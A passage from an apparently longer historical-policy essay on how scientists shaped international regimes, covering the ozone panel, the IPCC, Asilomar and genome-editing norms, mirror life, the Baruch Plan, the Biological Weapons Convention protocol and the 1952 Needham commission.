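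Falkner's evidence shows that firms had great power over the details, but not why engineers from similar industries were so much less helpful in 1979. By 1989, governments had adopted binding cuts, and the panel gave users a place to work on them together. Parson thinks the cuts were crucial to the panel's success, which makes it impossible to credit the panel alone.

The panel also advises on exemptions, where companies and governments have more reason to resist. The best-known example is methyl bromide, a highly toxic fumigant used by strawberry growers. According to E-International Relations, the United States warned in 2003 that its leadership in the treaty might suffer if it did not get the exemptions it wanted. Parson found that when an industry believed it could block further controls, assessments attracted few serious participants and produced weaker reports. Technical advice worked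 best on companies that had already accepted they would have to change.

### Villach and the six advisers

The success on ozone encouraged hopes for a similar treaty on climate. In October 1985, seven months after the Vienna Convention, 89 participants from 29 countries met in Villach, Austria, attending as individuals and not for their governments. UNEP and WMO convened the meeting with the International Council of Scientific Unions (ICSU), a non-governmental federation of national academies and international scientific unions.

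The Villach statement predicted that in the first half of the twenty-first century the world would warm more than ever before in human history. It called on scientists and policymakers to start examining policies together, and raised the possibility of a global convention. Franz (1997), in *The Development of an International Agenda for Climate Change*, compared the conference's findings with those of earlier assessments and found little new science, although people often describe Villach as the moment when scientists reached a consensus. The conference expected a doubling of carbon dioxide to warm the Earth by 1.5 to 4.5°C, the same range that an American academy report gave in 1979. It put more emphasis on other gases such as methane, which could bring an equivalent warming as early as 2030, but scientists had already pointed to their importance.

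The advice changed, which Franz attributes partly to the setting. The chairman recalled that participants had to "shed their national policy perspectives", and UNEP's director, Mostafa Tolba, pressed them for recommendations. Many participants were engineers or biologists who had not worked on climate before and found the forecasts alarming. The American scientist Thomas Malone had told Congress in 1984 that the uncertainties called for "caution not panic". At Villach he said he had reversed his position and that it was time to start framing a convention. An independent international meeting may have made this easier to say, but he also cited the progress on ozone, which had made a treaty seem more achievable.

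In July 1986 the three sponsors set up the Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases, and each nominated two members. Agrawala (1997), in *Explaining the Evolution of the IPCC Structure and Process*, describes how few resources the group had. The Swedish meteorologist Bert Bolin, one of the six members, complained that it had "no money and no muscle". It had no duty to report to any government, and one observer compared its members to private consultants for the heads of the three organisations. Another member, Gordon Goodman, raised money from an American foundation for two workshops in 1987, where participants proposed that governments limit warming to 0.1°C per decade and sea-level rise to between 20 and 50 millimetres per decade.

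Agrawala considers these limits scientifically weak because different ecosystems can tolerate different rates of change. How much warming is tolerable also depends on values, on which scientists have no special authority. In June 1988 a conference in Toronto went further and called for a 20% cut in carbon dioxide emissions by 2005, but governments had no obligation to respond. The advisory group met for the last time in 1990.

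### A panel that belongs to governments

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) replaced the six advisers. After Villach, Tolba wrote to the American secretary of state, George Shultz, urging action, and American officials disagreed about how to answer. The Department of Energy, which had its own climate assessment, objected that government officials had not prepared the Villach report. The White House thought the evidence too weak to justify expensive measures. The EPA and the State Department favoured a convention but wanted governments to help settle the science. An intergovernmental assessment suited them all because it postponed action but made a later treaty more likely.

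The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Creating the IPCC* attributes the American preference for an intergovernmental panel to fear that independent scientists would make more strong statements like those at Toronto. The dates do not support the link to Toronto, because WMO's executive council had asked for an intergovernmental body in June 1987, a year before that conference. But the wish to put officials in charge was real, and it dated back to the reaction to Villach. WMO and UNEP founded the panel in 1988, and it first met that November with Bolin as chair.

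Scientists write the IPCC's long reports, and both experts and governments review the drafts. About 700 experts from 58 countries joined the first round of review for one part of the assessment published in 1995. Government delegates then approve the summary for policymakers line by line, by consensus. Oil exporters want to stress uncertainty and small island states the danger, while rich and poor countries each prefer to highlight the other's emissions. At a 1990 meeting in Sweden, exhausted delegates were shouting at one another around the podium at four in the morning.

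The arrangement has drawbacks, since the wording tends towards what the most reluctant government will accept and the reviews take time. In 1994 the chairman of the climate negotiations complained publicly that the panel could not supply what he needed in time. In 1995 governments refused to approve a report on the economics of climate change. One of its chapters had used estimates that valued a life at $1.5 million in rich countries and $150,000 in developing countries.

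Yet participation gave the panel's findings a standing that Villach's had lacked. The number of countries outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, that attended the panel's main sessions rose from 14 in 1988 to 98 in 1995. Governments that had approved a summary word by word could not easily dismiss it later as the opinion of foreign activists. Jean Ripert, who chaired the negotiations for the 1992 climate convention until 1993, said that the negotiations would "definitely not" have succeeded without the IPCC. He thought it had educated officials and made them more willing to negotiate. Ripert had led one of the panel's committees, so he was not neutral, but he was well placed to see what had influenced the delegates.

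| | Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases | IPCC | Ozone technology panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 1986 | 1988 | 1988 |
| Who takes part | Six scientists | Governments, and hundreds of scientists as authors and reviewers | Mainly engineers from industry |
| Who controls the final wording | The members | Governments, for the summaries | The panel |
| Binding cuts when it began | None | None | 50% for CFCs |

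### Why firmer science brought weaker promises

Grundmann pointed out in *Ozone and climate scientific consensus and leadership* (2006) that governments agreed to strict rules on ozone while the science was uncertain, but to much weaker rules on climate despite broad scientific agreement. The 1992 climate convention set no binding limits on emissions. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol required developed countries to cut theirs by an average of about 5%. Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, each government chooses its own target.

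The cost of acting explains much of this. Suppose a government expects a problem to do 100 units of damage if the scientists are right, and that a treaty would prevent all of it. If the treaty costs the country 10 units, it is worth joining as long as the scientists have more than a 10% chance of being right. If it costs 90, that chance must be above 90%. If it costs 120, the treaty is not worth joining even if the scientists are certain to be right. Real governments do not calculate so neatly, but ozone resembled the low-cost case. Five companies in four countries dominated CFC production, and substitutes were becoming available. Carbon dioxide, by contrast, comes from power stations, transport, factories and farmland in every country. Each government would also bear the full cost of its own cuts but share the benefit with the rest of the world, so it is tempted to wait for others to act.

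Scientific agreement on climate was also limited. Researchers agreed that human activity was warming the planet, but not on how much. The IPCC's 2013 report gave 1.5 to 4.5°C as the likely warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, the same range as in 1979. The panel had raised the lower end to 2°C in 2007, but the 2013 report reversed that change. A government that wanted to delay could accept that the problem was real and still dispute whether acting on it was worth the expense.

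Political leadership on ozone and climate also differed. A group of influential governments already wanted an ozone treaty when negotiations began, and the United States pressed hard for cuts in 1987. Agrawala finds no such coalition on climate in 1985, and the American government was divided. Some large developing countries, notably Brazil and Mexico, distrusted a process in which they had played little part, and helped move the negotiations to the UN General Assembly.

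The IPCC's cautious design probably did not cause the weak obligations. Independent scientists had proposed firm limits in 1987 and 1988, but governments did not adopt them. The design may have done more harm to the IPCC's work on reducing emissions. The working group on that subject used similar procedures to the group on atmospheric science, and Parson judges the early reports on reducing emissions too broad to be useful. Few engineers from industry took part. Experts had joined the ozone panel because their employers faced a 50% cut, and no energy company faced anything comparable.

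## Setting the profession's own rules: recombinant DNA and human genome editing

The engineers on the ozone technology panel worked out how to meet limits that governments had already adopted. A profession can also set rules that its members follow in many countries before any government has negotiated over the subject. Its leading researchers ask colleagues everywhere to pause one type of experiment, then agree on precautions that would make it acceptable. These rules have no legal force at first, but they gain it, or something close to it, when the organisations that scientists depend on adopt them. A funder can withdraw a grant, a journal can refuse a paper, and a parliament can eventually write the rule into law. If enough countries adopt the same precautions, they form an international regime without a treaty.

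Molecular biologists took this route in the 1970s, and scientists have cited their example ever since.

### The pause of 1974

In the early 1970s biochemists learned to join pieces of DNA from different organisms. A bacterium that takes in this recombinant DNA can copy it each time the cell divides, so researchers can grow large amounts of a single gene. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He postponed the experiment after colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped.

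The US National Academy of Sciences then asked Berg to chair a committee on the hazards. In July 1974 the committee published a letter asking scientists worldwide to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that multiplies in bacteria. The eleven signatories, who included several of the people best able to do this work, were putting it off themselves. Nobody is known to have broken the pause.

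### What the Asilomar conference agreed

The letter also called for an international meeting, which took place from 24 to 27 February 1975 at the Asilomar Conference Center in Pacific Grove, California (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*). Most of the roughly 150 participants were American molecular biologists. Scientists from about a dozen other countries, including the Soviet Union, also attended, as did a few lawyers and a group of journalists. Russo, in *Reconsidering Asilomar*, calls it an elite group, and the laboratory technicians who would face the greatest risk had no real voice in it.

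The participants disagreed about how dangerous the work was. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) recommended matching the strength of containment to the estimated risk and revising both as knowledge improved, so the participants did not have to agree on the size of the danger. It described four levels of containment.

| Level of risk | An experiment at this level | Main precautions |
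|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or drinking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Joining DNA from harmless bacteria that do not normally exchange genes | No pipetting by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that produces fine droplets |
| Moderate | Putting random fragments of mammal DNA into bacteria | Gloves, air pressure lower than outside so that air flows inwards, weakened bacteria |
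| High | Making a virulent human pathogen resistant to a useful drug | Air locks, showers on leaving, filtered or incinerated exhaust air |

The weakened bacteria were the most original idea. Researchers could breed strains unable to survive outside the laboratory, so an accidental escape would do little harm. The participants agreed to share improved strains freely, which let laboratories with little money comply too.

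They also ruled out, for the time being, cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, cloning toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of any culture that could make harmful products. On the last day only a handful voted against the statement.

The summary statement does not mention weapons. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, had opened the meeting by setting aside biological warfare and the use of the technique to alter human genes. Berg later explained that these uses seemed remote, while a laboratory accident could happen at once. The narrow agenda made agreement possible in four days. It also limited the participants' promises to accidents, although the Soviet Union was secretly enlarging its biological weapons programme in breach of the Biological Weapons Convention it had signed in 1972.

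### From a statement to enforceable rules

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, had helped pay for the conference. In June 1976 it issued guidelines that kept the four levels of physical containment, added grades of weakened bacteria, and required universities to set up committees to review experiments. A scientist who ignored the guidelines could lose NIH money.

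The British government set up a working party after the July 1974 letter, and it reported to Parliament in January 1975, a month before Asilomar. The conference therefore cannot have been the origin of British policy, and the letter was probably more important abroad. Britain created an advisory group to vet experiments in 1976 and made notification a legal duty in 1978. Canada, France, West Germany, Japan and other countries wrote rules without a treaty, drawing on the American or British ones.

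NIH acted on its threat to withhold grants. In 1980 Martin Cline, a blood specialist at the University of California, Los Angeles, treated two patients with recombinant DNA in Israel and Italy without his university's approval. Although the treatments took place abroad, NIH withdrew funding from him, and he gave up his post as head of his division.

### Why compliance was easy

Asilomar's reputation as a success rests partly on conditions the scientists did not create. Few laboratories had the skills for the work in 1974, so the field could rely on good behaviour without the inspectors a larger one would need. If each laboratory able to do a forbidden experiment independently has a 99% chance of obeying the rule, the chance that all of them obey is 0.99^10, or about 90%, with ten laboratories. It falls to 37% with 100 and is close to zero with 1,000.

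Most of those laboratories also depended on a few public funders. Few companies worked in the field yet; Genentech, the first well-known firm built on recombinant DNA, was founded in April 1976. The NIH guidelines never bound companies that took no federal money, but firms generally followed them anyway, partly to avoid stricter rules. Congress was considering bills to regulate the whole field, though none passed, and the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, had temporarily stopped some of the research at Harvard and MIT.

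Scientists also gave up little. The original pause lasted about seven months, and most could then resume their work with better equipment. As the work continued without a serious accident, NIH relaxed its guidelines from the late 1970s. The profession never had to give up a profitable line of research for decades, so its behaviour in 1975 is poor evidence of whether it would do so if asked.

The scientists still had influence. Governments had shown little interest in the subject before July 1974, and the Asilomar categories reappear in the rules that followed. The documentary evidence that scientists shaped the content and timing of the rules is stronger than it is for the ABM Treaty. The conditions explain why scientists followed the rules once they were in place.

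### The 2015 summit and its condition

CRISPR, a molecular tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place, made altering genes in living cells much easier after 2012. Most medical uses change only the patient's body cells. Heritable, or germline, editing changes an egg, a sperm or an embryo, and any resulting child can pass the change on. In April 2015 researchers in Guangzhou alarmed many scientists by reporting that they had edited human embryos, though these embryos could not have developed into babies.

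That December the US National Academy of Sciences, the US National Academy of Medicine, the Royal Society and the Chinese Academy of Sciences held a summit in Washington. Genetic Literacy Project's *International CRISPR summit ends in human genome editing slow down* (2015) reproduces a news report that called the Chinese academy's participation a coup, because Chinese scientists had seemed to be racing ahead alone. The report also predicted that scientists almost everywhere would respect the academies' moral authority, as they had after 1975. Baltimore chaired the twelve-member organising committee, which included Berg and two scientists from institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Duanqing Pei and Qi Zhou.

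The National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015) gives the committee's conclusion. Its members called any clinical use of germline editing "irresponsible" until two conditions held:

1. researchers had resolved the relevant questions of safety and efficacy, with a proper weighing of risks, potential benefits and alternatives;
2. there was "broad societal consensus" that the proposed application was appropriate.

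The committee said laboratory research on embryos could continue, but nobody should use an edited embryo to start a pregnancy. Any clinical use would have to meet conditions that included regulatory oversight, and the committee found that no proposed use met them at the time.

Many people called this a moratorium, although the statement did not use the word and set no period. The second condition was also vague. The Asilomar recommendations had specified which cabinet and which bacteria a scientist should use, but the 2015 statement did not name anyone who could declare that a society had reached consensus, or settle whether one country's consensus was enough. It recognised each nation's authority over activities in its own jurisdiction and asked the four academies to lead a continuing international forum. According to the Royal Society's *International Gene Editing Summit* (2015), the academies'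 presidents welcomed that request.

In 2017 the US academies said in a report that clinical trials might become permissible for serious diseases under strict criteria. They meant to describe a distant possibility, but the change of tone made the boundary look less firm and appears to have encouraged He Jiankui.

### He Jiankui and the reaction in China

He Jiankui, a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, announced his work in November 2018, just before the second summit, in Hong Kong. *Call for a 10-Year Moratorium on Heritable Human Genome Editing* (Foong, 2025) recounts his claim that he had used CRISPR to make twin girls, known as Lulu and Nana, resistant to HIV. He had recruited couples in which the man had HIV and tried to disable CCR5, a gene whose protein the virus uses to enter cells.

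The experiment failed the first 2015 condition simply because an alternative existed, since clinics can already wash sperm to prevent infection from the father. The edits also differed from the natural mutation that protects some people, and nobody knew what effects they would have. The experiment failed the second condition because He had kept the pregnancy secret, so no society could have agreed to it.

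The National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018) recalls the 2015 standard and condemns the experiment as irresponsible. In China, the website of the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, reported the experiment as a breakthrough and then removed the article. Within a day or so, more than 120 Chinese scientists published a joint statement calling the experiment crazy and a blow to the reputation of Chinese research. The Genetics Society of China and the Chinese Society for Stem Cell Research condemned it, and CAST dropped He from the candidates for a national award for young scientists. The science ministry ordered him to stop.

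In January 2019 investigators in Guangdong province reported that He Jiankui had raised his own money, evaded supervision and used a forged ethics approval. His university dismissed him. That December a Shenzhen court convicted him of practising medicine illegally, sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan. Two collaborators received lighter sentences. Chinese health authorities had banned genetic manipulation of embryos for reproduction since 2003, but the ban carried no criminal penalty.

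The government then filled that gap in several steps:

- **Civil law.** The Civil Code of 2020 requires medical and scientific work on human genes and embryos to follow the law, respect ethics and avoid harm to health.
- **Criminal law.** Since March 2021 it has been a crime to implant a gene-edited or cloned human embryo in a person or an animal if the circumstances are serious. The penalty is up to three years in prison, or up to seven in the worst cases.
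- **Ethics review.** China set up a national science ethics committee, and rules of 2023 require outside experts to re-examine the riskiest projects.
- **Genome editing.** Guidelines from the science ministry in 2024 rule out clinical research on germline editing for the present.

Enforcement still depends on hospitals and universities that may want the research to go ahead. *What China's Gene-Editing Deaths Reveal About Its Biotech Industry* (Qiu, 2026) describes a young girl who died in 2025 after an experimental treatment in Shanghai. The treatment used non-heritable editing, so the embryo rules did not apply, but it went through the same system of local review. The hospital approved it before it had results from toxicology tests on monkeys, and the consent form did not warn that she could die. The researchers published their preclinical work a year later without disclosing her death.

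### Did the statement constrain anyone?

He Jiankui's secrecy suggests that he expected others to stop him. The 2015 statement may not have been the reason, since China's 2003 rule and the need for hospital approval already gave him cause to hide his work. Several American scientists knew about his plans or the pregnancy before the announcement. Some told him they disapproved, but nobody alerted the authorities or made the matter public. The academies had declared what was irresponsible but had not told scientists where to report it.

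The statement may have deterred other people, who would have left no trace. The absence of other known births between 2015 and 2018 is only weak evidence that it did, because many countries already banned the procedure and the technique was unreliable. Even without a summit, there would probably have been no other known births.

There is better evidence that it was useful afterwards. Critics did not need to spend months arguing over whether such an experiment could have been acceptable in 2018, because the leading academies had published an answer three years earlier. In China, critics could cite a standard that two Chinese scientists had helped write, so it was hard to dismiss as foreign interference. When the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said in 2019 that he wanted to implant edited embryos, Russia's health ministry called the plan premature, and no birth followed. By then he faced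 both an international norm and a government that was alert to the scandal, and their effects are impossible to separate.

The Chinese criminal law is harder to credit to the academies. Its ban on implanting edited embryos matches the 2015 statement, but it also matches the older Chinese rule. The government, embarrassed by He Jiankui's experiment, would probably have added a penalty to that rule even without the summit. The statement seems to have given people a standard for judging He's work, but it seems to have done little to stop him.

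### From scientists' promises to governments' promises

In March 2019 eighteen scientists and ethicists from seven countries, including Berg and four people working in China, proposed a firmer arrangement. BioSpace's *Alliance for Regenerative Medicine Issues Guiding Ethical Principles for Gene Editing* quotes their proposal that nations voluntarily commit not to approve any clinical use unless certain conditions were met, while keeping the right to decide for themselves. The group appealed to governments, which can punish a scientist who ignores colleagues.

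No government-level framework followed. In 2020, a commission of the US academies and the Royal Society described what the first acceptable uses might look like. In 2023, a third summit, in London, concluded that heritable editing remained unacceptable. The Chinese Academy of Sciences was not among the hosts in Hong Kong or London, so the joint leadership proposed in the 2015 statement did not last in its original form.

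On 27 May 2025 three organisations called for a ten-year moratorium on human germline editing: the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, which has more than 400 members, including companies; the International Society for Cell and Gene Therapy (ISCT); and the American Society of Gene and Cell Therapy (Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium*, 2025). They propose to strengthen legal bans, deny funding and academic rewards for unsanctioned work, and restrict access to equipment and materials. These measures are closer to the methods that worked in the 1970s than anything in the 2015 statement. The organisations also have a commercial reason to want these measures, because another scandal could damage public trust in ordinary gene therapy. According to BioNews' *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human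 germline*, the call has no legal force, and its sponsors hope to guide legislatures.

Heritable genome editing now has commercial backers. ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025) responded in November to reports of commercial efforts to make the practice seem normal. Preventive, an American start-up, had raised about $30 million for research on it. Researchers have also moved on to base editing, which changes single letters of DNA without cutting both strands. The Irish Times' *Recent advances in human embryo gene editing raise more questions* (2026) reported in June that the newer method may make it possible to engineer embryos. Coverage in *Chemical & Engineering News* that month, which ISCT lists, was more guarded, reporting that base editing fixed some mutations in embryos and created others. As the safety problems shrink, the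 decision to proceed will depend more on the second condition set in 2015, which nobody has ever defined.

That condition can be unsettled even within one country, as in South Africa. According to Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026), the national ethics council included a section on the practice in its 2024 guidelines but withdrew it in 2025 after scientists, lawyers, ethicists and patient advocates objected. A national dialogue in October 2026 began a wider consultation. That month, two American bioethicists called in JAMA for standards with credible international oversight, according to *Rochester bioethicist urges rules before heritable gene editing advances* (2026).

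### Mirror life

Biologists are now trying to agree on a rule for mirror life before anyone can create it. Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right hands. All known organisms build proteins from left-handed amino acids and DNA from right-handed components. Mirror life would use the opposite forms. It does not exist and could not evolve from existing life, but scientists might one day assemble a mirror bacterium in a laboratory.

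In December 2024, 38 scientists warned against creating mirror bacteria. *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life*, by Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, argues that immune systems recognise microbes largely by molecular shape and might therefore fail to react to a mirror bacterium. Viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect it, and many predators might be unable to digest it. It could feed on nutrients that have no handedness and spread through many ecosystems, infecting people, animals and plants. The scientists concede that their analysis is uncertain. They also report that most of them began as sceptics and that some had a long-term goal of creating mirror bacteria, which makes their warning more persuasive than one from lifelong opponents.

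Some scientists recommend banning attempts to create mirror bacteria and want funders to refuse to pay for them. They would also block certain components, such as a complete mirror genome, and consider monitoring sales of the building blocks of mirror DNA. They would leave most work on individual mirror molecules alone, since it may lead to drugs that the body breaks down slowly.

Some conditions resemble those of 1974. Few laboratories work on the subject, public money supports much of the work, and the paper puts the capability at least a decade away. But matching containment to risk, the central method adopted at Asilomar, doesn't help here. According to the paper, engineered safeguards could fail and other people could remove them. A single organism might be enough to cause harm, so the calculation about the ten laboratories applies fully.

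Ireland (2026) reports in *Danger in the mirror* that several American funders have confirmed they will not support attempts to create mirror life. A 2025 conference marking Asilomar's fiftieth anniversary produced a statement against creating it unless research shows that the risks are not severe, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. As of February 2026, the major scientific bodies had not declared a moratorium. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research group, thought that a ban limited to work directly aimed at mirror life should have been uncontroversial.

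Scientists in China have taken part from the start. Three of the 38 authors work at institutions in Shenzhen, Tianjin and Shanghai, and the paper cites the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, a code of conduct that Chinese and foreign experts developed together. UESTC's *Professor Lei Ruipeng Attends Paris Conference on Risks from Mirror Life* (2025) reports that Lei, a Chinese ethicist who had called for reform after the He affair, attended the first international conference on the risks, at the Institut Pasteur in June 2025. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace has since convened an international group to draft policy recommendations. The group's four co-chairs serve as individuals. *GCBR Organization Updates, July 2026* (2026) lists another meeting planned with the National University of Singapore.

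The most important dissenter, Ting Zhu, also works in China, at Westlake University in Hangzhou, where he leads one of the most advanced programmes on mirror-image molecules. SNS's commentary newsletter *How Close Is Mirror Life Really?* (2026) describes him as the only leading researcher in the field who did not sign the warning. Wikipedia's *Mirror-image life* quotes another sceptic, the American biosecurity expert Gigi Gronvall, who supports open discussion but considers bans on research and funding premature.

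The practical dispute is over intermediate steps. A mirror ribosome, the machine that assembles proteins, would make mirror drugs easier to produce but also remove a large obstacle to mirror life. Fady would prefer that nobody build one, but could accept it if nobody ever put it into a cell. American funders cannot impose that condition on a laboratory in Hangzhou, but the National Natural Science Foundation of China could impose it on the projects it funds. The foundation has supported work on a mirror version of the process that turns genes into proteins.

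## Expert backing that changed nothing or served a state's case

The American funders who enforced the rules on recombinant DNA wanted those rules to work. Scientists have achieved less when governments wanted something else. Some have designed an agreement that a government took up and then altered or dropped. Others have certified a state's accusation against an enemy, or helped conceal that their own state was breaking a treaty. Such cases look clear in hindsight, so it is fairer to ask what an outsider could have noticed at the time: who chose the witnesses, whether anyone else could examine the raw data, and whether experts could openly disagree.

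### A plan to own the world's uranium

In January 1946 the American secretary of state, James Byrnes, asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, for a policy on the international control of atomic energy. The committee gave the work to five consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company. The only physicist was Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the bomb, and the other three came from industry. According to the State Department's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the consultants spent more than seven weeks almost entirely on this work, visiting the atomic plants and questioning scientists and geologists.

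The consultants concluded that inspection alone would fail, because as long as every country could run its own plants for making nuclear fuel, an inspector would have to show that a little material had gone missing from a legal plant. If only an international authority could own such plants, an inspector could prove a violation just by finding a national one.

*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes how the plan would have worked. An Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations would have owned the world's uranium mines, refineries and fuel plants. It would have spread them among countries so that no single state would hold them all if the arrangement broke down. Governments could still have run power stations on "denatured" fuel, which experts at the time wrongly believed could not be used in bombs.

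President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal to the United Nations. Los Alamos National Laboratory explains that Truman would not give up American weapons without a guarantee that the Soviet Union could not build its own. Baruch kept the international authority but changed much else. *The Manhattan Project* notes that the consultants had deliberately avoided punishment and the veto, and Baruch made both central. Five days after Baruch's speech in June 1946, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied with his own plan.

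| | Consultants' plan, March 1946 | Baruch Plan, June 1946 | Gromyko's plan, June 1946 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mines and refineries | The authority owns them | Largely left to private industry | States keep them |
| Early steps | Set up the authority, then hand over American bombs and plants in phases | Survey Soviet resources | Ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months |
| Punishment | Not mentioned | Swift and certain, possibly including atomic attack | Left to each country's own laws |
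| Security Council veto | Not mentioned | Abolished for atomic matters | Kept |

The public argument was about the veto, which probably mattered little because the only real punishment for a great power was war. The order of the steps mattered more. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would begin by revealing its resources while the United States gave up almost nothing. If the process then collapsed, the United States would know more about its rival and still have its bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto. Gromyko's plan put the risk on the United States, which would have disarmed at once while nobody controlled the materials for making new bombs. The consultants had not fully solved this problem either, since their plan let American production continue until the authority existed.

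In December 1946 the UN Atomic Energy Commission approved the Baruch Plan by ten votes to none. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which other governments understood as a veto. The consultants' original version would probably have failed too, since Stalin had started a bomb programme in 1943 and gave it top priority after Hiroshima. Zaidi and Dafoe judge that the plan had more than enough reasons to fail, including conflicting interests around the world and growing mistrust. They find that by mid-1946 the American and Soviet governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda.

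The scientists' argument still reached people with power, and most of their design became official American policy within three months. But the agreement also needed Stalin, whom they had no means of persuading. A domestic campaign in the same months, which didn't need Soviet agreement, fared better. Young scientists from the bomb project went to Washington to oppose a bill that they feared would put even university research under military secrecy. Von Hippel reports that members of Congress were eager to meet them. The bill stalled, and Congress put atomic energy under a civilian commission instead. Public interest then faded, most of the scientists returned to their laboratories, and they lost their influence.

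The State Department had published the consultants' plan, so readers in 1946 could see what Baruch had changed. Oppenheimer, the plan's main designer, later said that he had given up hope on the day Baruch was appointed. He said he had not thought it the time to say so publicly, and his silence looked like support to outsiders.

### The protocol that never reached a vote

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection system, so in 1991 its parties asked government experts whether verification was feasible. The experts examined 21 possible measures and reported in 1993 that some, especially in combination, could make cheating harder to hide. Negotiations on a binding protocol began in 1995.

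Scientists outside government had done some of the preparatory work. Von Hippel writes that Pugwash working groups developed the technical basis for biological as well as nuclear agreements through the 1980s. In the 1990s the molecular biologist Barbara Hatch Rosenberg led a working group on verification at the Federation of American Scientists. Malcolm Dando and Graham Pearson of the University of Bradford sent the delegates detailed comments on successive drafts. Pearson was a former head of Britain's chemical and biological defence establishment.

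By the spring of 2001 the chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had a draft of about 200 pages. Under it, governments would declare their most relevant laboratories and factories. A new organisation would visit a random selection of them, ask about anything unclear, and investigate if one party accused another of a breach. On 25 July the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations that the United States would not support the draft and that no rewording could make it acceptable. He argued that it would not catch cheats and would put military and commercial secrets at risk.

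The first objection was serious because equipment that makes vaccines can also serve a weapons programme, so a visitor seldom sees anything clearly illegal. Suppose a country has 1,000 relevant sites, two of which hide weapons work. A visit arouses suspicion at half of the sites that hide weapons work and at 5% of the others. Visits to every site would then produce one correct alarm and about fifty false ones, so any given alarm would have a 2% chance of being right.

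Supporters replied that random visits were meant to check that declarations were accurate and make it riskier to hide illegal work inside a declared site, not to find weapons. An investigation would start from specific evidence, so any alarm it raised would be much more likely to be true. Supporters also complained that American negotiators had spent years narrowing the visits and were now rejecting the text as too weak.

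Other interests were involved too. American drug companies disliked random visits. In September 2001 *The New York Times* revealed secret American research projects on defence against biological weapons, which inspectors would have been bound to ask about. That December the United States proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate, and the parties had to suspend their review conference for a year. The group never resumed its work. Other countries were obstacles too. Russia wanted agreed lists and thresholds, and Iran and China objected to Western export controls. Still, most delegations had been ready to keep negotiating from Tóth's text.

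The independent scientists had influenced a draft, which bound no government. There had been signs of trouble well before 2001. President Clinton endorsed an international inspection system in his State of the Union address of January 1998, but his agencies disagreed about it and the drug industry had objected publicly. The limits US delegates were asking for in Geneva gave scientists a better indication of whether the United States intended to sign than the president's speech did.

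### The Needham commission

Unlike the scientists behind the atomic plan and the protocol, who wanted an agreement, a group of foreign scientists travelled to China in 1952 to judge an accusation. That February, during the Korean War, North Korea and China announced that American aircraft were dropping infected insects on their territory. The United States denied it and asked the International Committee of the Red Cross to investigate. The World Health Organization offered to help fight any epidemic. North Korea and China refused both, saying that neither body was free of political influence.

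The scientists accepted a commission from the World Peace Council, which the Soviet Communist Party controlled. The request came from Guo Moruo, head of China's official peace committee and president of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The Needham Research Institute's *Joseph Needham in China and Korea, 1952* records that the academy invited the group's best-known member, the Cambridge biochemist Joseph Needham. He was a Fellow of the Royal Society, had run Britain's scientific mission in wartime China and spoke Chinese. The other members came from Sweden, France, Italy, Brazil and the Soviet Union.

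*The Courage of Galileo* (Buchanan, 2001) uses Needham's papers to show how he came to take part. He did not feel qualified and agreed only after other scientists failed to come forward. But he had strong reasons to believe the charge. Japan had used biological weapons in China during the Second World War, and Needham said he had investigated this in 1944. He also knew some of the Chinese bacteriologists and thought that Westerners dismissed them out of prejudice. He wrote to his wife that one of his aims was to show that "Chinese scientists are ok". In April, two months before he left, a newspaper quoted him as saying that the evidence seemed to show that germ warfare had been used.

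The commission met 39 times between 23 June and 12 August and travelled to north-east China and North Korea. It saw specimens, metal containers and laboratory results, and heard from witnesses and from captured American airmen, who confessed. Needham typed the 665-page report himself. The commission concluded that American forces had used bacteriological weapons against China and North Korea.

According to Leitenberg's *China's False Allegations of the Use of Biological Weapons* (2016), the members did no field investigation of their own. A reporter asked Needham what proof he had that a sample of plague bacteria came from a suspicious swarm of voles, as his hosts had told him. "None," he answered. He granted that the affair could have been a patriotic conspiracy, but said, "I prefer to believe the Chinese were not acting parts." The Swedish member, Andrea Andreen, likewise told the press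 that the delegates had implicitly believed the evidence they were given.

#### What the Soviet documents indicate

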